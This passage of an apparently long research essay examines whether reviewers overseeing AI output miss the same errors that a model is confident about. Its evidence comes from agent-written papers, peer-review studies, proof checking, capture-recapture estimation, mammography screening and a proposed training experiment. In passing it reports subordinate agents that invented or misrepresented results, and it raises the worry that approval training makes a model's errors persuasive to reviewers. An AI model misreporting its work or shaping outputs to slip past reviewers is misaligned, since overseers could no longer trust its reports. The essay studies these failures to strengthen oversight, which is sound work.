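In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) found that agents' activations predicted success on interactive tasks in Bash, SQL and Python consistently better than signals taken from the text and its token probabilities. The models they tested had between 6.7 and 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the method would work for frontier agents on much longer tasks.

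### Two research papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of experts reviewing long agent work. The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6.

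The reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, found the experimental choices bizarre and the writing so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to test a few possible ways to detect a shift in a model's data and conclude that no such signal could work.

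The agents' own review process had also rejected every draft, so these weren't shared misses. Its reviews raised many of the same problems as the experts' reviews, though it mostly gave a "weak reject" and listed the serious flaws alongside minor ones. A rule based on these reviews would have sent both papers to a person. But one of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, so the result would have depended on which tool the company used. Kirgis and colleagues note that because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether the agents recognised poor research in their self-reviews or simply rejected everything.

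It is less clear whether sampling would have flagged these papers. The failures recurred in all five runs, including one in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the data-shift question. The agents tended to drop ambitious ideas after small experiments and never restarted from a better one. On the data-shift question, both models reported a negative finding, so a company that compared only their conclusions would have seen agreement. This pattern looks more like bias than variance. The sample is small, and nobody measured how much each contributed, but the pattern is evidence against the idea that long work mostly fails in a different way each time. Ten attempts at each question would also have required a model budget of up to $30,000 per paper.

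The reviewers in this study were about as well prepared as reviewers can be, because they had spent months on the same questions. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Ordinary conference reviewers have much less time, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

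### Planted errors in peer review

Grades like these don't show how many errors a reviewer missed. Researchers can measure that by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report.

In a large study involving the *BMJ*, a medical journal, researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the major errors and missed about seven in ten. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none.

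Most of these reviewers found something wrong, which might be enough to stop a paper with nine major errors. But if a long output had only one error, and it was as hard to spot as the average planted one, a typical reviewer would approve the output about 70% of the time.

The reviewers also varied a lot. For the paper with an average of 2.58, the standard deviation was 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same independent chance of finding each error. Some reviewers were probably more thorough than others, or more inclined to write down everything they noticed.

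Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. But *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a study of real omissions in medical trial reports, in which reviewers also missed more than they found.

### Reviewing long programs and proofs

Running the program helps code reviewers, but it doesn't solve the problem of length. The contractors in the OpenAI study described earlier could run the code and still missed many planted bugs in short programs. A patch across four files gives reviewers more places to look, and a fault may appear only when the files interact.

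A single gap can invalidate a long mathematical proof. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a research paper may not be much easier than producing it. It also notes that mathematicians judge human papers partly by signs such as clear exposition and careful treatment of special cases. A model can produce these signs even when its proof is unsound.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on current research problems whose solutions aren't public. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, its organisers found some of the first solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that some of the errors were ones no person who understood the words would make. His account counts against the idea that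 reviewers miss errors because they would have made them too. The difficulty here seems to be finding a strange mistake in a long argument.

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers ran a more formal test of four systems and recruited expert referees. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used the referees' reports on 16 of the proofs. Two or three mathematicians had read each proof, and they found 24 distinct errors in 13 of the 16. So specialists can catch many errors in model-written proofs when they have time to work through the argument.

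The third round, in October 2026, gave systems a reason to withhold doubtful proofs, because a wrong proof could score below zero while a blank submission scored zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system based on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems. The referees judged three of its five answers correct. The other two may have contained errors that Siege did not flag and the referees caught, or they may have been partial results that Siege acknowledged as incomplete, which the scoring rules allowed.

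### The errors that never enter the record

Almost all of this evidence is biased because it includes only faults that someone caught. When nobody catches the fault in a long output, the output is recorded as correct, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often experts miss faults. If experts review 100 faulty outputs and miss 40, the record contains 60 faults, all of them caught. If they miss 80, it contains 20 faults, also all caught.

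The list of errors in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has this problem. It contains only errors that referees raised, so the three proofs in which they raised none are correct by definition. If every referee overlooked a gap in one of those proofs, a program that found it would be marked down for a false alarm. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five. Their count likewise couldn't include any case that fooled both the main agent and the people reading the logs.

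It can remain unclear for a while whether a long proof is correct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The assessments contained no confirmed substantive error in a main result that still stood. But they differed in depth, and reviewers had only partly checked several of the results on which the proofs depended. The proofs may well be right, but the assessments could also look like this if the proofs contained errors that both the model and the reviewers had missed.

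A later check can reveal errors that the first reviewers missed. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorem statements from a leading journal into formal code and reviewed the translations. The team then had two AI models audit each file in three rounds, and checked the findings by hand. The audits revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. For another seven papers, they revealed that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. People made all these errors, so they are not evidence about a model's confidence. But if the team had stopped after the human review, it would have had 50 reviewed translations with no known mistakes.

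## How to count errors that neither the model nor the reviewer reported

If a company uses its reviewers' verdicts as the correct labels, it records every shared miss as a correct output. This makes both the model and the reviewers look better than they are. In the strong-overlap example, a model that reported 99.5% confidence in every unflagged output would look perfectly calibrated against these labels, although only 95% of those outputs are correct.

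If a reviewer's own verdicts are used as the labels, that reviewer's measured miss rate is always zero. Using a second reviewer's labels only partly fixes this. In the earlier example of 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, the second reviewer catches 50 errors, and the first catches 41 of those. Measured against the second reviewer's labels, the first reviewer therefore appears to miss 18% of errors, when the real figure is 50%.

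### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If many animals in the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. Software engineers do the same with two inspectors who look for defects separately. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the standard estimate from the assumption that the inspectors' finds are independent. With the model as one inspector and the reviewer as the other, it is

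$$\hat N=\frac{\text{errors flagged}\times\text{errors caught}}{\text{errors both flagged and caught}}.$$

Here is what it gives when there are really 100 errors, of which the model flags 60 and the reviewer can catch 50.

| | Independence | Strong overlap | Reverse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged and caught | 30 | 46 | 14 |
| Flagged, caught or both | 80 | 64 | 96 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 65 | 214 |
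| Estimated shared misses | 20 | 1 | 118 |
| True shared misses | 20 | 36 | 4 |

The method undercounts errors exactly when there is overlap. In the strong-overlap column, the company knows of 64 errors and estimates that about one more remains, but 36 more remain.

The formula also needs data that confidence-triggered review doesn't produce. A flagged output may be correct, so the company needs a stronger check to identify the wrong outputs that the model flagged and the reviewer approved. The reviewer also has to check unflagged outputs. Otherwise the reviewer catches no errors among them, and the formula estimates zero shared misses.

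Results from software inspection are mixed. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections in 48 scenarios and compared six estimators. The best one led to fairly accurate decisions about whether to reinspect a document, although it assumes all defects are equally easy to find. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the models substantially underestimated the number of defects. These findings are compatible, because a poor estimate can still lead to the right decision about whether to reinspect.

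A third check can help measure the dependence between the first two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. It suggests that hospital records and disease registers in France overlap because the same doctors often supply both. A model's training labels and the later reviews of its output could be dependent in a similar way if the same kind of people produce both.

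Suppose a test suite catches half of the easy errors and half of the hard ones. It finds 50 errors, including 18 that neither the model nor the reviewer reported. To estimate how many errors all three missed, a common method assumes that the link between any two checks is equally strong whether or not the third caught the error. If $n_{110}$ is the number of errors that only the first two caught, and so on, the estimate is

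$$\hat n_{000}=\frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}}.$$

In this case the formula gives 18, which is correct. But if the third check is a second reviewer with the same weaknesses as the first, it gives about 388 when the true number is 32.

The company couldn't tell from its own data which estimate to trust. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every such method needs an assumption about how the observed cases relate to the unobserved ones, and that this assumption can't be tested with the observed cases. Two models can fit the data equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if no assumption can be justified.

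A company could at least report how its estimate changes with the assumption. Let $\alpha$ be the odds that the reviewer catches a flagged error, divided by the odds that they catch an unflagged one. In the strong-overlap example, the estimated number of shared misses is $\alpha\times14\times4/46$. This is about 1 if $\alpha=1$, 12 if $\alpha=10$ and 37 if $\alpha=30$, which is close to the true value of $\alpha$.

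### Planted errors

The company can also plant errors, as studies of peer review do to test reviewers. It would then record whether the model flagged each error and whether the reviewer caught it.

If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, they presumably catch about half of the natural ones too. If they catch 50 natural errors, the estimated total of natural errors is 100. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the natural ones. If the planted errors are easier to notice and reviewers catch 40 of them, the estimate falls to about 63.

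Planted errors can make the confidence signal look better too. The model didn't write the planted error, so it may give those words a low probability because it would have written something else. Its own sampled answers will probably also disagree with the planted one. Both signals may miss a mistake that the model makes naturally and repeats. Gemma, for example, accepted its own wrong answers more often than it accepted GPT-4o's, although the questions differed in difficulty.

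Real errors discovered later avoid some of these problems. A company that discovers the leap-day bug could put the original function, with its original confidence score, among the outputs it gives to reviewers who haven't seen it. The company could learn more about natural mistakes from a collection of such errors, but the collection would still exclude errors that nobody has found.

### Stronger checks on a sample

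A stronger check can supply the missing labels. This could be a panel of experts with no time limit for a factual answer, a large set of tests that neither the model nor the reviewer has seen for a program, or a formal proof for a theorem. But as earlier examples showed, experts can share the reviewers' misconception, tests can fail to trigger the fault, and a formal proof can prove a different claim.

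These checks are expensive, but the company can use them on a random sample. In the strong-overlap example, 36 of the 796 outputs that neither the model nor the reviewer would flag are wrong. If experts check 200 of the 796 and catch every error, they will find about nine, which scales up to the correct total of 36. The count could easily vary by chance from 4 to 14, which would give an estimate between 16 and 56. That is imprecise, but much better than the capture-recapture estimate of one.

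The sample that experts check has to include outputs that both the model and the reviewer passed, because experts who only settle disagreements will never see an error that both missed. The company should also sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately, because a single sample may contain too few unflagged errors to show how often reviewers miss them.

If the experts also miss some errors, the count is too low. A panel that catches 80% of the errors in the sample would find about seven, which gives an estimate of 29. The result is still useful as a minimum, unless the panel also rejects correct outputs.

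### How large an audit has to be

A company may only want to know whether unflagged errors are rare. If 1% of unflagged outputs are wrong and auditors catch every error in the outputs they check, the chance of finding at least one error in a random sample of $n$ is $1-0.99^n$. That chance reaches 95% at 299 outputs.

If auditors catch only a share $c$ of the errors, the chance becomes $1-(1-0.01c)^n$, and the sample has to be much larger.

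| Share of errors that auditors catch | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 10% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic applies to an audit that finds no errors. If auditors who catch every error find none in 299 outputs, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If they catch only a tenth of errors, the result only rules out rates above about 10%.

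When ordinary reviewers do the audit, $c$ is $1-h_U$, where $h_U$ is the share of unflagged errors they would miss. The company needs to know $h_U$ to choose the sample size, but it can't learn $h_U$ from an audit in which those reviewers supply the labels. A larger sample doesn't help with errors that every auditor would miss, because $c$ is zero for those errors.

### Cancers that surface later

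Some errors eventually show up on their own. The subscription function will fail on 29 February 2028 if someone subscribes that day, even if the reviewer approved it. In breast cancer screening, missed errors show up more systematically. Radiologists look for cancer in mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and some women whose mammograms they pass as normal are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening. Doctors call these cases interval cancers.

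An interval cancer isn't always a reviewer's error, because the cancer may not have been visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland and saw no abnormality in 82 cases (69%).

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a form of confidence-triggered review with German data. The AI system marks a mammogram as normal if its cancer score is very low and as suspicious if the score is very high. A radiologist decides the cases in between. For those cases, the simulation used the radiologists' original decisions, made without AI.

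They tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

| | Share of cancers found | Share of normal examinations passed |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI correctly passed 63% of examinations as normal without a radiologist. This looks like strong evidence for complementarity.

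But the data contained only cancers that screening had detected. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, so the AI could get credit for finding a cancer that one of them missed and the other found. A cancer that both missed wasn't in the data. The study therefore couldn't count the shared misses that matter most, the cancers that both radiologists missed and the AI confidently classified as normal. Vara, the company that developed the system, funded the study and employed several of its researchers.

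In the control group of a Swedish trial, where two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, screening found 73.8% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed at screening or in the interval afterwards. If screening at the German sites found the same share, it missed roughly 990 cancers in addition to the 2,793 in the test. The results in the table would be the same even if the AI had confidently classified all the missed cancers as normal.

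### The MASAI trial

That trial, called MASAI, did count interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

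Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group over two years of follow-up, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, but it makes an increase of more than about 18% unlikely. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with no increase in false alarms, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

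This is good evidence that a screening programme can use a model's score to reduce review without missing more cancers. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test leaving outputs unreviewed. The marks may also have helped radiologists find cancers, which could have made up for any missed because of fewer second readings. The trial measured the combined effect of the marks and the reduced second reading.

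### Overlap between radiologists and AI

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, gives more direct evidence of overlap. It measured how often an AI system gave its highest score to mammograms from women with cancer. The system did so for 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 44.5% of interval cancers. An older version had scored 87.1% and 45.0%, so the update improved detection of cancers that radiologists already found, but not of those they didn't.

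We can estimate the overlap by treating the highest score as a flag and using the 73.8% detection rate from Sweden. Of every 100 cancers, the AI would leave about 19 unflagged, and radiologists would have missed 15 of those. If the misses were independent, only five would be shared. The radiologists' estimated miss rate is 75% on unflagged cancers ($h_U$) and 14% on flagged ones ($h_F$).

That is a large gap, but cancers that weren't yet visible could explain all of it. If the Swiss figure also applied here, 18 of the 26 interval cancers would have shown no visible abnormality, which is more than the 15 shared misses. The overlap would then mostly reflect the limits of mammograms and be very weak evidence of similarities between AI and radiologists.

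An older British experiment helps with this problem because the researchers asked experts which cancers were visible. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave trained readers 60 cases, including 30 cancers. A computer aid that marks suspicious areas had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong area on eleven, and put no marks on nine. Twenty readers saw the aid's marks, and 19 others read the same mammograms without them. This table shows the share of cancers the readers missed.

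| | Correctly marked cancers | Wrongly marked cancers | Unmarked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who didn't see the marks | 10% | 34% | 54% |
| Readers who saw the marks | 19% | 47% | 79% |

The top row shows overlap that the aid couldn't have caused, because these readers never saw its output. They were much worse at finding the cancers that the aid missed. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible, but even without those, the readers missed 46% of the unmarked cancers.

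The bottom row suggests that the aid's failures also misled people. Some readers may have taken the absence of marks as a sign that the mammogram was normal, and so searched less carefully or dismissed something they had noticed. A reviewer who sees that a model is 95% confident could react the same way.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the aid had missed, and only five unmarked cancers remained after they removed the invisible ones. They also didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. Readers who saw the marks did worse even on the correctly marked cancers, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

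Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, had already explained why researchers need both rows. They compared a reader's miss rate when the aid fails with the rate when it succeeds. A large difference could mean that the aid influences the reader, or that some cancers are hard for both. Data from readers who all see the aid's output can't separate the two explanations.

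### What screening can't tell us about approval training

The most useful lesson from breast screening is to follow up on the cases that everyone passed. A company could do this for code by recording the model's confidence when it writes a program and linking later failures to that record. This is harder for advice or research summaries, because a wrong answer may never cause a visible failure, or people may blame the failure on something else.

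The error rates themselves don't carry over to language models. If radiologists tend to miss a certain kind of tumour, that doesn't make such tumours more common or change how they look, but training a model on human approval can do both to the errors reviewers miss. A screening study can therefore measure shared difficulty and the influence of a machine's output, but not the effect of this training.

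Training a screening AI partly resembles training a model on human approval. The only cancers in the training data for Leibig and colleagues' system were ones that screening had found, so it had no examples of those that both radiologists had missed. That could make the system's misses more like the radiologists'. But the researchers took their normal examples from women whose later screening was also clear, which should have kept most missed cancers from being labeled normal. Approval training has no such safeguard if raters mark a wrong answer as good.

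### The decisive experiment

Programming is a good place to compare $h_U$ and $h_F$ before and after approval training, because a large hidden test suite can provide ground truth that doesn't depend on the reviewers.

The researchers would start with one model and train two further versions of it, one on human approval and the other on rewards for true correctness, with the same amount of training. All three versions would then attempt the same tasks. Without the version trained on correctness, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change in overlap came from training on approval or from reinforcement learning in general.

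For every program, the researchers would record stated confidence, token probability, agreement among samples and the output of a probe. Training may raise confidence for all outputs, so they should report results both at a fixed threshold and at thresholds where each version of the model flags the same share of its outputs. Otherwise, a change in $h_U$ might only reflect a different mix of errors above the threshold.

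Reviewers would judge a mixture of right and wrong programs without knowing which version wrote them. The researchers would randomly assign some reviewers a few minutes and no tools, others half an hour and the ability to run code, and others an afternoon with a test suite and an AI critic. Another group would see the model's confidence, so that the researchers could measure how it affects reviewers' decisions. The hidden tests that decide correctness would have to be separate from any tests used in review or training.

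The researchers would need many errors to get a clear answer. Suppose $h_U$ and $h_F$ are both 50% before approval training, and $h_U$ then rises to 65% while $h_F$ stays the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, they would need about 340 flagged and 340 unflagged errors from each version of the model, with one reviewer per error. If 5% of unflagged programs are wrong, they would have to test about 6,800 unflagged programs from each version to find that many. Automatic tests make this practical, and people would only need to review the errors and a comparable number of correct programs.

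This table gives hypothetical results and the view that each would support.

| View it would support | Before training: $h_U$ / $h_F$ | After approval training: $h_U$ / $h_F$ | After training on correctness: $h_U$ / $h_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval training creates overlap | 50% / 50% | 75% / 45% | 50% / 50% |
| Shared difficulty or misconceptions create overlap | 75% / 45% | 75% / 45% | 75% / 45% |
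| Approval training makes errors persuasive but doesn't create overlap | 50% / 50% | 70% / 70% | 50% / 50% |
| Models and people mostly fail on different items | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |

The researchers should also report how many errors each version makes and what share of them it leaves unflagged. To separate filtering from persuasion, they could repeat the comparison on only the tasks that all three versions got wrong, much as Wen and colleagues did with their two versions.

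Comparing the results for different reviewers would test whether other checks can catch the shared misses. If $h_U$ is 75% for reviewers with a few minutes but 15% for those with an afternoon and a test suite, most shared misses come from hurried review, and the company could catch them by spending more on reviewing a sample of unflagged outputs. If $h_U$ stays near 75% even for the best-equipped reviewers, the worry about approval training is much more serious.

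The researchers would need a second set of tasks, all factual questions, to distinguish shared difficulty from shared misconceptions. They could ask reviewers for their own answers before showing them the model's. Reviewers who share a misconception with the model will often give the same wrong answer. If the question is just difficult, they are more likely to give differing answers or say they don't know.
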